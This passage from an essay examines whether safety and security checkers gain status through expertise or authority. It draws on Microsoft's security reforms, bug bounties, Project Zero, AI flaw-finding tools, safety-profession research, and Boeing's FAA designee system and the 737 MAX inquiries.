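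Microsoft came to value security expertise after computer worms spread through its products and customers complained. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees in a memo to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. The company then halted much Windows development for weeks while thousands of developers took training and searched their code for flaws. It later made a security process compulsory for most products. A security adviser worked with each product team from early on, and each product had a final security review before release. If the adviser and the team couldn't agree, the team had to fix the problem or take the dispute to senior executives.

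The final review gave Microsoft's security staff formal authority, so their higher status can't be due to expertise alone. Gates's memo also supports Perrow, since designers had a new reason to care about security once the head of the company asked for it. And Microsoft's executives were responding to customers. Still, the company needed people who could find the flaws, and it began inviting outside hackers, including some who had embarrassed it, to speak to its engineers.

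Companies also began to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape offered rewards in 1995, Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and Microsoft, which had long refused, announced payments of up to $100,000 in 2013. Researchers don't need a degree or a job interview to earn a reward, so rewards are an unusually direct test of ability. The income is unreliable, though, because a researcher can work for weeks and find nothing.

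Google went further in 2014 with Project Zero, a team of well-known researchers employed full-time to find serious flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. They report each flaw privately and normally give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. In January 2015 they published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk, but Google kept the 90-day deadline and soon added a short grace period for companies whose fix was nearly ready.

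In Woods's terms, Project Zero is independent, informed and informative, but not very involved, because its researchers take no part in designing the products they criticise. The deadline partly makes up for this, because a company that ignores the researchers will have to explain itself to its customers. According to Project Zero's own figures, companies took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. They may have become faster for other reasons too, such as automatic updates and criticism from other researchers.

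Expertise alone may not explain the status of security researchers, because they could also threaten to publish what they found. A NASA safety engineer who found a flaw in a booster could normally tell only NASA, but a security researcher could tell everyone about a flaw in a company's product. The company then had to act whether or not it respected the researcher. Perhaps companies feared researchers first and learned to respect them once they had to deal with them. Expertise still made the threat credible, since nobody would worry about a researcher whose reports were usually wrong.

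### Why attack has more status than maintenance

The security researchers who gained status were mostly people who find flaws. Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology, found a similar imbalance in the US military. In *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), she asks how military cyber work, which often resembles civilian computer security, came to count as warfighting, and which parts of it did so most easily.

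She distinguishes work directed at threats, such as attacking an adversary's network or hunting an intruder in one's own, from work that reduces vulnerabilities, such as installing software updates and teaching people safe habits. In her history, which runs from the late 1960s to 2018, the threat work gained the status of warfighting much more readily. The armed services admire fighting, and pursuing an intruder involves an opponent, while keeping computers up to date looks like technical support.

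The difference in status doesn't seem to depend on how useful or difficult the work is. Keeping a large military network up to date is hard because updates might break the old software on some of its machines. Slayton argues that the low status of this work affects military operations, which depend on the same neglected systems.

Her study also shows that defence can have high status. Military staff who hunted intruders did better than those who tried to keep intruders out, although both were defending. In civilian security, the inventors of public-key cryptography, which protects much internet traffic, won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. In 2012 Microsoft awarded $200,000 for a new technique that made a common class of flaw harder to exploit.

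Prestige seems to go to work that produces something new that colleagues can inspect and attribute to a person, so the claim that it goes to finding flaws rather than preventing them is too simple. Discovering a flaw and inventing a new form of encryption both produce something of this kind, but installing every update on time for a year doesn't. Perrow's designers similarly preferred new equipment to equipment that was easy to maintain. The achievements that Wilson chose as the NASA centre's most important were also investigations with definite results.

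Ordinary safety work rarely produces results of this kind. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, whose most common tasks included checking compliance, writing procedures and inspecting workplaces. It also reports that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals make their organisations safer. That may be because the effect is hard to measure, and the people surveyed were mostly workplace safety staff. But few of those tasks would appeal to a talented designer.

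Recruiting an elite may not raise the status of all safety staff. If the best people join to investigate interesting problems, someone else still has to keep the hazard logs, and that person may lose status by comparison. Companies can reward prevention directly. In 2013, Google began paying outsiders for improvements that made important open-source software more secure, even if they hadn't found a particular flaw. But it's easier to decide how much to pay for the discovery of one dangerous flaw than for work that prevents many.

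### What happens when software finds the flaws

AI systems that search for flaws have begun to change which skills are scarce. In June 2025 an automated system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes, although XBOW's staff reviewed the system's reports before submitting them. In August Google said that Big Sleep, an AI system built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found 20 flaws in open-source software. Human experts also checked Big Sleep's reports.

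The same month, DARPA held the final of a competition for systems that find and repair flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. This matters for status because it suggests machines may take over some of the tedious maintenance as well as finding flaws.

Easier discovery of flaws has both helped and burdened the people who maintain software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained through 2025 about reports, evidently written by AI, of flaws that didn't exist. His small team had to read each one. But that autumn he praised researchers whose AI tools had found dozens of real faults in curl. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, largely to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

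A report of a flaw used to be fairly good evidence that its author was skilled, and the profession built much of its status on that. Such a report is weaker evidence today, because someone can produce a convincing one without understanding the program. People who can tell a real flaw from a false one, and repair it without breaking something else, ought to gain status. So far, these cases show that such people have more work, but not that employers pay them more or promote them more often. The change gave Stenberg's team much more work, but hardly any of it was the kind that makes a researcher famous.

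## The view that a stronger safety staff is the wrong goal

Perrow, the Columbia board and Woods all wanted the specialists who check other people's work to have more influence. Some safety researchers doubt that this would make much difference. They think a system's safety depends on how people design, equip and run it, and that a company can have a large and respected safety department while its work remains dangerous.

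### The case against a powerful safety department

People outside the safety department make most of the decisions that affect whether a system is safe. A designer chooses the valve, a manager decides how many people work the night shift, and an operator notices that a pump sounds wrong. They usually know the system better than the safety staff who check their work, and they can change it without persuading anyone else. A sceptic would therefore rather spend money on their tools, training and time than on more safety staff.

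Suppose Martin's brake company has a serious accident and responds by giving him six assistants and the title of vice-president. To be thorough, his department asks the designers to fill in a hazard form for every part. The designers start leaving hazards to Martin's people, who are paid to find them, and treating an approved form as proof that a brake is safe. Martin's people spend so much time on the forms that they rarely see a brake. Martin gains status, but fewer people at the company may be thinking about how its brakes could fail.

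Something similar happened at some American reactor construction sites, where executives left parts of the work to the quality assurance programme. The safety profession also recognises the danger. The International Network of Safety and Health Practitioner Organisations (INSHPO), which represents professional bodies in several countries, has published a framework describing what safety staff do. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, its developers avoided the title "safety manager" because it might suggest that line managers could hand over their responsibility for safety.

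Sceptics can also point to Naval Reactors, which has no separate safety organisation. But its engineers can still refuse a manager, so the example is a good argument against a separate safety department but not against giving engineers their own power to refuse.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Andrew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, drew the distinction between safety work and the safety of work in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Sceptics can use this distinction to explain how a busy safety department might fail to prevent injuries.

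Before a crew repairs a water main beside a busy road, the supervisor fills in a "Take 5" card, a short checklist of hazards. Filling in the card is safety work, whereas putting a concrete barrier between the crew and the traffic improves the safety of work, because a car that leaves the road will hit the barrier first. The card may help too, but only if it makes the supervisor notice the traffic and ask for a barrier, and the depot has one to send.

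*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, lists four things that directly affect safety: the surroundings and equipment, the other people nearby, how the person does the task, and the tools. Risk assessments, inductions and injury statistics affect safety only if they lead to a change in one of these. People can reasonably disagree about how often that happens.

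Rae suggested that companies do so much safety work anyway because they need to show clients and inspectors that they are safe, need to keep their management systems running, and want to show themselves that they care. Provan's example of this work was a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware chain. Rae gave the example of the "safety moment", a brief talk about safety that opens meetings at many companies. He had never met anyone who seriously believed that this made people safer. He thought companies did it because the rest of the meeting would involve decisions that compromised safety.

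In their 2019 article, they argue that a company may need safety work even when it prevents no injuries, because regulators and customers would otherwise not let the company operate. It is very hard to show that injuries have been prevented, so companies present evidence of safety work instead. A safety department can therefore win a bigger budget and the gratitude of executives by producing convincing documents, whether or not anyone is safer. If so, a department's high status is not a reliable sign that it makes people safer.

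Safety work can also do harm. Provan said that people who expect criticism for departing from a procedure do the minimum and hide the rest. Field staff at one company told him, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." This anecdote from a talk is believable, but it does not show how common the problem is.

The distinction is also less clear for people who check designs than for people who supervise a road crew. Anyone can see whether a road crew's barrier is in place, but a dangerous interaction between two aircraft systems may be visible only in an analysis done long before the aircraft is built. That analysis is safety work, and it may be the only way to find the hazard while it is still cheap to remove. A hazard log that merely justifies the designers' earlier decisions looks much the same on paper, so nobody can tell the two apart by counting documents.

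### What safety professionals do with their time

The evidence comes largely from Provan's doctoral research with Rae and Sidney Dekker. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) reviewed more than 100 publications and identified 25 institutional, relational and individual factors that shape a safety professional's role. It found a "dearth" of empirical research into what safety professionals do, so the list records what other authors thought important and doesn't measure how much each factor matters.

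Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues had safety students interview safety professionals for a follow-up, *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (2022). They found all 25 factors in practice and noticed that some depended on others. But the students had used the review's categories to prepare their questions, so it is not very surprising that the answers fitted those categories.

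For *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), Provan interviewed 13 senior safety professionals at one large energy company. He asked them about their background, how companies should manage safety, their role and their greatest successes. In *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?* (Rae and Provan), a podcast about the study, Provan says that everyone he interviewed thought relationships with decision-makers mattered more than formal authority. They still wanted the authority in case persuasion failed. They described themselves as partners who supported managers, but they also felt a moral duty to step in when a decision became too dangerous.

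Rae thinks this conflict is harder for safety professionals than for lawyers or engineers. A lawyer can tell a manager what the law is, and an engineer can point to a calculation. But most safety decisions are also engineering, operational or financial decisions, so safety professionals have few subjects on which other people automatically defer to them.

The interviews also suggest that expertise does not always bring respect. About half the participants had a safety degree, and the rest had come from jobs such as pilot, paramedic or mechanic. Each group belittled the other's preparation, and some of the graduates admitted they had learned nothing useful at university. If the profession cannot agree on what its members should know, a design engineer will have trouble judging who is good at the job.

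Provan chose a single company so that differences between employers would not obscure what the participants had in common, but this meant he could not tell whether their shared beliefs came from the profession or from the company. He was also a safety professional, which helped him understand what participants meant but may have made some answers seem more natural to him than to an outsider. The interviews recorded what people believed about their work, which may differ from what they did.

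The next study, *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), therefore included observation. The researchers interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher working among them observed them for more than 240 hours. The study sorted their tasks into four kinds. Demonstrated work shows other people that the company is safe, social work expresses concern for safety, administrative work keeps the management system running, and physical work reduces the danger itself.

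They found plenty of the first three kinds but no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and made little use of safety research. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives took priority.

This evidence can support the sceptics or the opposite conclusion. If managers' goals always come first, safety staff may do paperwork because nobody lets them do anything else. The Safety and Health Innovation Network cites research in which managers regularly asked safety staff about technical details but rarely consulted them before choosing new machinery. In a British thesis, Grayham (1987) attributed most of the variation in safety practitioners' roles and performance to the control that employers and managers had over them. More authority might therefore free safety staff to do physical work,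 or it might only let them demand more paperwork. We cannot tell which from the ethnography, because it did not compare these staff with professionals who had more authority.

The sample was also small and left out junior staff, who may spend more time on site and less on administration. It covered safety professionals in general, not specifically the system safety engineers who analyse designs.

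### Whether safety professionals prevent injuries

Studies of accident rates test the sceptics' claim more directly. Borys (2014) reviewed them in *The Value Proposition for the Occupational Health and Safety Professional*, which INSHPO commissioned and the Canadian Society of Safety Engineering sponsored. He retrieved 58 articles and ranked them by the strength of their evidence, with two in the strongest class, 22 in the two middle classes and 34 in the weakest. None came near the standards of a medical trial, so he designed his own scale, and the strongest class is strong only compared with the rest.

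The two strongest studies both looked at construction, and both favoured safety professionals. For *Superior safety performance*, Cameron, Hare and Duff sent a questionnaire to 101 British construction companies, which together employed 660 safety professionals. Companies with an in-house safety professional had an accident rate 60 per cent lower than those that used only outside consultants. Companies that gave the professional management authority had a rate 60 per cent lower than those where the professional only gave advice.

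The result on authority is the best evidence against the sceptics. But the study did not account for safety culture, and a company that puts a safety professional among its senior managers probably takes safety seriously in other ways. Companies with highly trained line managers also had lower accident rates, as the sceptics would expect. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, a British body for safety professionals, paid for the research but required it to be peer reviewed.

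Cameron and colleagues advised companies with a turnover of at least £35 million to spend 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of it on safety professionals, and found that the benefit diminished above that level. For a company with a turnover of £35 million, this is £35,000 to £70,000 a year, perhaps one or two salaries. These figures fit a small safety staff with access to senior managers better than they fit Martin's new department.

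The other study, by Rebbitt in 2012, compared the number of safety professionals with death rates in American, British and Canadian construction. Having more professionals was associated with lower death rates, but having more safety practitioners, who have less formal training, was not. Rebbitt concluded that safety professionals save lives. However, laws, equipment and building methods also affect death rates, and a correlation cannot separate their effects from the staff's. The contrast with practitioners is still interesting because their numbers had grown too. If deaths had just happened to fall while the whole occupation expanded, one would expect both groups to show the same pattern.

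Outside construction, the results are less favourable. Borys reports a study of 62 American hospitals in which safety professionals had no effect on injury rates. Offshore oil and gas installations with a safety professional had worse safety figures in two successive years, possibly because the professionals encouraged people to report accidents. In a study of 40 British organisations, those with more competent safety advice performed slightly worse. The study's suggested explanation is that dangerous industries hire better-qualified advisers, but the sample was too small to test this.

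So two kinds of selection distort the results in opposite directions. Safety professionals look effective if well-run companies hire them, and ineffective if dangerous companies do. Borys tends to look for reasons to discount the unfavourable results and is more generous with the others. In a survey of 40 successful contractors, success was credited to measures such as drug testing and planning before each task, and he suggested that the safety professional had probably introduced them.

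In the 1970s, researchers for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tried to solve the selection problem by surveying 42 pairs of companies, matched in industry, size and region but with very different accident rates. Worker training, including lectures by the safety specialist, was one of eight factors associated with fewer accidents. When the researchers visited seven of the pairs, the specialist was no longer among the factors.

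They then studied five plants with the lowest injury rates in the country. In four of them the safety director spoke to the plant manager every day, and safety staff approved changes to the workplace and to production procedures. The researchers listed the safety officer's "rank and stature" among the marks of a safe company. But this stage included no plants with high injury rates, whose safety officers may have had the same rank and daily conversations.

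A Dutch evaluation of 17 safety projects at 29 companies offers some support to both sides. Projects were five times more likely to fail if neither a senior manager nor the safety professional was driving them, which suggests that either one can get a project done.

More recent research on government inspectors has a much better design. For some years, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration chose which workplaces to inspect by whether their past injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces just above and just below it were presumably similar except in their chance of being inspected. Li and Singleton (2019) used this cutoff in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* to show that inspections reduced injuries serious enough to keep people off work or restrict what they could do. Inspectors with legal powers are very different from employees, but the result counts against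 the strongest form of the sceptics' view, because people who neither designed nor ran the work made it safer.

### Why someone has to contradict the line

Line staff who are responsible for safety are also responsible for the schedule. Suppose a brake company has no safety engineer, and on Thursday a designer finds a possible fault in a brake due for release on Monday. She has to decide whether to delay her own project over a doubt that may prove wrong. If she decides the fault is unlikely, nobody else will know there was a decision to make. Even if she is honest, she may judge the risk differently from someone who would not have to explain the delay.

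The early American missile programs show what can happen when safety is everyone's responsibility but nobody's specific job. Assigning the job is not enough either, since NASA had safety staff during Columbia's last flight and they stayed silent. The line organization needs someone who understands the problem, hears about it in time and is secure enough to disagree.

Provan's views have moved in this direction. When he first studied the interviews, he thought it was inconsistent for safety professionals to hold managers accountable for decisions and then take over the ones they disliked. He later decided that they need to do both. Rae compares them to a tax accountant, who helps clients pay less tax but refuses to help them break the law. Safety professionals have a harder task, because tax law is written down, while they often have to work out for themselves when to refuse.

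The person who contradicts line managers need not belong to an in-house department. *Professionals without a profession* (Madsen, Hasle and Limborg, 2019) describes how Danish companies long left safety mostly to line managers and employee representatives. Advisers from outside occupational health services supported them, and companies in selected high-risk industries had to join these services. In 2003 the government abolished compulsory membership, and many of the advisers took jobs inside large companies.

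The older Danish arrangement, with its employee representatives and outside advisers, had some of what the sceptics want while ensuring that someone could challenge managers. An employee representative may have to do the dangerous job personally, and so has a good reason to object to a bad plan. An outside adviser does not depend on one manager for promotion, but one who visits only occasionally may miss a decision that an in-house colleague would have heard about at lunch. Madsen and colleagues trace the history of the advisers but do not compare injuries before and after 2003, so their work shows that the arrangement is possible without establishing whether it is safer.

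### What evidence would settle it

If the sceptics are right, a company that strengthens its safety staff and changes nothing else should produce more documents but no fewer injuries. Borys proposes more studies of matched companies with high and low accident rates. These studies would be cheap, but two companies of the same size in the same industry can still differ in how good their managers are.

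It would be better to find companies that had to strengthen their safety staff for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. South Korea seems to offer an example. Choi and Hwang, in *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement*, reported that Dongkuk Steel had enlarged its safety staff by 40 per cent and Hyundai Heavy Industries by 20 per cent shortly before the Act took effect. But the Act also let the authorities hold chief executives accountable for serious accidents, so any fall in deaths could be due to the larger safety staff or to executives paying more attention to safety. A rule that required a safety professional only above a certain number of employees would make a cleaner test, because researchers could compare companies just above and just below the threshold.

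They would also have to choose their measure carefully, because a good safety professional may increase the number of reported injuries by persuading people to report them. Deaths are harder to hide, but most companies have too few for a meaningful comparison.

For design work, a company could run the experiment itself. It could assign safety engineers to every project and, on a randomly chosen half of the projects, give them the power to delay a release. On the rest, they could only advise. Reviewers who did not know which group a project belonged to could count the hazards left in the finished designs. The company could also record who found each hazard. If designers found fewer when safety engineers could delay a release, that would support the sceptics' fear that a strong checker makes other people less careful. The finished designs might still be safer if the safety engineers more than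 made up the difference.

An experiment like this would need someone to watch the engineers at work, since many hazards disappear from a sketch before anyone records them. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) argues that safety science is stagnating for lack of empirical progress and should study ordinary work instead of accidents. Ordinary design work, such as Ruth's conversations over early sketches, would be a good place to start.

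## Whether sign-off works when the employer pays the signer

American aircraft manufacturers already employ people who can refuse, with legal force, to approve a design or a finished aircraft. Boeing has more than 1,000 of these designees, who make findings on behalf of the FAA. If the power to refuse approval raises a checker's status, designees should have high status. But they work for the company whose products they approve, and its managers have had considerable influence over their pay and promotion.

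The FAA relies on designees because it has too few engineers to do the work itself. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that company units routinely handle more than 90 per cent of the certification work on large airliners. Designees also know the aircraft better than most government engineers could. NASA's trouble with Starliner shows the risk of relying on checkers who lack that knowledge.

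### From individual designees to company units

Congress first allowed the government to delegate this work in the 1920s. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, called designees, to do it. Boeing paid the designees who worked there, but an FAA engineer supervised their approvals, so a designee who had doubts knew whom to call at the FAA.

In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company instead of a person. The company sets up a unit of employees who make the findings. Boeing has had this authorisation since 2009. The rules appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of the expert panel that also described the decline of Boeing's human factors group. A designee making a finding is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The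 company must give designees enough authority and make sure their other duties don't interfere.

Congress changed the arrangement again in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes.

| | Individual designees | Company unit from 2009 | Company unit under the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the designee | The FAA, usually from people the company puts forward | The company, under procedures the FAA has approved | The company, but the FAA must approve new members |
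| Who pays | The employer | The employer | The employer |
| Who supervises the findings | An FAA engineer | The company's unit, which the FAA oversees | The company's unit, with an FAA adviser for designees at the largest manufacturers |

Boeing paid its designees under all three arrangements, so pay alone can't explain why pressure might have grown after 2009. The bigger change was that Boeing managers came between the designees and the FAA. There was a reasonable case for this, since the FAA could hold the company responsible for the whole unit, and FAA engineers could spend their time on the riskiest parts of a design instead of supervising individuals. The belief that the older designees were freer probably rests mostly on memory, because all the existing surveys date from after the change.

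### Whether designees were an elite

An appointment from the FAA probably carried some prestige, since it showed that someone outside the company had reviewed an engineer's record and trusted it, but the evidence for this is thin. Many designees were presumably good engineers, because the FAA requires relevant experience and the panel found that Boeing's more advanced experts were taking on more and more of the delegated work, which left them less time to train younger engineers. The panel did not report how many designees belonged to Boeing's Technical Fellowship, a career track on which leading engineers can advance without becoming managers. If designees often became fellows, that would be good evidence that Boeing valued the work.

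Boeing was also offering designees incentive pay, possibly because too few people wanted the job. The panel heard that experienced designees were leaving and that Boeing was not replacing them. But many senior engineers retired during the pandemic, so the departures are weak evidence that people didn't want the job.

Colleagues can respect an engineer's knowledge of flight controls and still resent the engineer for refusing to sign. Some designees felt they had little influence, regardless of their reputation as engineers. In 2021, one Boeing employee told the FAA of a culture in which they were "supposed to be a rubber stamp", according to Stars and Stripes.

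### Mechanics and dispatchers

Airlines also depend on the signatures of people they pay. After maintenance, an airliner can't carry passengers again until an authorised person, usually a licensed mechanic, signs that it is airworthy. If a mistake in the work could endanger the aircraft, someone other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect it. The airline must also stop anyone outside the inspection organisation from overruling the inspector, except a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance. Under a rule like this, a senior enough manager could still have overruled Martin at the brake company, but the project manager could not have bypassed him.

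Boeing let employees inspect the quality of their own work in some fabrication and assembly operations around Seattle and in Salt Lake City, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The FAA acknowledged to the subcommittee that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

Scheduled airlines in the United States also need a licensed dispatcher's consent for each flight. The dispatcher works out the route and fuel, follows the weather, and shares legal responsibility with the captain for the decision to go. The airline pays them both, and the flight can't leave unless they both agree.

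Refusing is easier for a dispatcher than for a designee for two reasons. A dispatcher who resigns can take the licence to another airline, whereas a designee who leaves Boeing loses the designation. The delay is also shorter, perhaps a few hours when a dispatcher holds a flight for a thunderstorm, while rejecting part of a flight-control system could delay a new aircraft by months. Dispatchers still have much less prestige than captains, so shared legal responsibility evidently doesn't bring equal status.

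### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The House committee that investigated the MAX called the arrangement an inherent conflict of interest. It documented several cases in which Boeing designees didn't give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Designees have a legal role, but Business Jet Traveler reports that in some of these cases a designee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 without passing them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design.

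In the same year, Boeing surveyed its designees. According to Stars and Stripes, about a third were worried about interference from other parts of the company and about what would happen if they reported it. The House Transportation Committee discussed the survey in its chapter on production pressure. Two senior Boeing officials dismissed these worries when the committee's staff asked about them.

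Senator Tammy Duckworth described another case, involving the MCAS flight-control software, at a hearing in April 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2025). She said an internal memo showed that Boeing had planned to play down MCAS to avoid scrutiny and to avoid using its name with a regulator, and that a designee had approved the plan. Duckworth was a critic of Boeing and was summarising the memo, so the designee's reasons are unclear. But if her summary is fair, protection from retaliation would not have helped, because the designee apparently agreed with the company.

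The clearest allegations of pressure came from Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. In 2020 the FAA alleged that managers there had pushed designees to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), a manager in the unit reported undue pressure and was then refused an interview for a promotion, although the FAA considered this manager highly qualified. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.2 million to settle the allegations. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but they describe in unusual detail how a company might punish a checker without dismissing anyone.

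All these cases come from investigators who were looking for trouble. The House Transportation Committee's majority staff wrote its report, according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). They started with two crashes and worked backwards, so they had no reason to look for designees who refused to sign and got their way, though there may have been many.

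### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It gave the FAA a say in who becomes a designee and made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with one. Supervisors who do can be fined personally. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving designees other duties that conflict with their findings. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and limited the FAA's ability to delegate approval of critical design features before checking the assumptions behind them.

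It also required the FAA to provide advisers for designees at the manufacturers of the largest aircraft and their engine suppliers. Tom Galantowicz, Boeing's chief safety officer and the head of its ODA unit, told Aviation Week in 2022 that the FAA had assigned someone to every Boeing designee. This restored part of the old system, in which each designee had a contact at the FAA.

A contact at the FAA is useful only if the agency supports the designee in disputes with Boeing. FAA employees told the expert panel of cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the designee and the FAA team overseeing Boeing, without consulting either. A designee who has been overruled this way has little reason to refuse the next time. The law had made it riskier for a Boeing supervisor to pressure a designee, but a Boeing executive could still take the matter to FAA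 managers.

### What the surveys asked

Several surveys have asked Boeing employees about pressure. They differ in who was asked, who did the asking and what the question was.

| Date | Conducted by | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | Designees | Interference, and the consequences of reporting it | About a third were concerned |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 designees | Retaliation for reporting interference | 37.1% were concerned |
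| May to July 2021 | FAA | 32 Boeing employees, in interviews | The independence of the ODA unit | Some described conflicts of interest and pressure |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 designees | Retaliation for reporting interference | 24.1% expressed some concern |
| May 2024 | Boeing | About 2,100 manufacturing staff | Whether schedule pressure makes their team lower its standards | 47% gave a favourable answer |

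Only the 2019 and 2022 surveys are similar enough to compare, and even that comparison is risky. Boeing ran the first itself, while Integrity Lab, an outside firm that studies company culture, ran the second and worked with the FAA on the questions. The share of designees who had experienced interference, or thought they had, was 40.1 per cent in the first survey and 13.9 per cent in the second. Some of that difference may be real, but different wording could also have produced it, and designees may have been more or less candid with outsiders than with their employer.

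Another answer from 2022 is better evidence of improvement, because it doesn't depend on the earlier survey. When designees were asked whether interference was becoming less of a problem, 49.4 per cent said it was, 5.6 per cent said it was getting worse, and the rest had seen no change. Still, 24.1 per cent of those who replied, about 170 designees, had some fear of retaliation. The survey can't show how many of them had ever approved something they doubted.

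The FAA interviewed only 32 employees in 2021, too few to reliably estimate what percentage would complain about a lack of independence. What the employees described is more useful. Ian Won, the acting manager of the FAA's Boeing oversight office, wrote in his letter to Boeing that the company's structure strongly influenced how designees were appointed and managed, and gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". The FAA planned to follow up with an anonymous survey of all 1,400 people it then counted in the unit.

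The 2024 survey covered factory staff, not designees. Forty-seven per cent responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards". That does not mean the other 53 per cent saw their standards fall, because some may have had no opinion. Boeing concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant", while the FAA was limiting production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Managers reported about as much pressure as the people they managed. The pressure matters for designees because some of them approve aircraft from the same factories at the end of the process, when a refusal is most inconvenient.

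### The expert panel of 2024

The expert panel that Congress required in the 2020 law had more time and access than any of the surveys. It read seven existing surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations, with no dissent.

Boeing had reorganised in 2021 to separate the administration of the ODA unit from the company's design engineers and business units. The panel judged that this had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation, particularly over salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Some engineers in the unit rarely saw their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Each year Boeing audited how well the unit's engineers did their work for the FAA, and the company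 supervisor who controlled their pay and career took part.

Some designees who raised concerns said their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for. That kind of retaliation is hard to prove because managers often reassign people for good reasons. Employees also had reason to doubt the system for reporting it, because a manager could end up investigating a report from their own part of the company. Many employees distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting website and preferred to tell their manager, which doesn't help when the complaint is about that manager.

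The reorganisation also made some engineers and designees reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, partly because a heated argument might look like interference. In parts of Boeing, designees couldn't exchange information openly with designers during the design phase, and the panel thought this might be hampering the engineering. Leveson's principle was independence from project management but not from engineering. Boeing seems to have given designees some independence from both, and those outside the Seattle area felt especially isolated.

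The panel's findings show that retaliation could happen at Boeing, but not how common it was. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. The panel's members included the manager of the FAA office responsible for certifying Boeing's aircraft, though the panel still criticised FAA managers. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, but Boeing provided none. This is a serious gap, because Boeing presumably has the records to compare the pay rises and promotions of designees who had refused an approval with those of designees who had not.

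### Boeing's powers in late 2026

Boeing kept most of its delegated powers after the crashes. The main power it lost was issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each newly built aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two found comparable production quality over eight months, and that Boeing began issuing all the certificates for both aircraft again on 20 July 2026. Alternating weeks was a sensible design because both inspected the same factories at nearly the same time. But everyone involved knew about the comparison, and Boeing wanted its authority back, so it was probably more careful than usual. The comparison also covered finished aircraft, not designs like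 MCAS, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures on interference with designees.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the missing bolts that let a door plug blow out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a designee to sign off a 737 MAX that the designee had already concluded did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The employee did this two years after Boeing's reorganisation and three years after Congress banned interference by supervisors.

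Boeing paid in January 2026, but neither side announced it, and the public learned of it only in September. The fine was the largest the law allowed. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the Senate's investigation of the door plug accident, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He is probably right about the money, since $3.1 million is a small fraction of the price of one airliner. Losing the right to issue 737 MAX certificates for almost six years must have bothered Boeing more, and it gave Boeing's executives a reason to want designees whom the FAA trusted.

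In 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems and deal with allegations of undue pressure were "not effective" (AIN, 2024). The inspector general has since begun another examination of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

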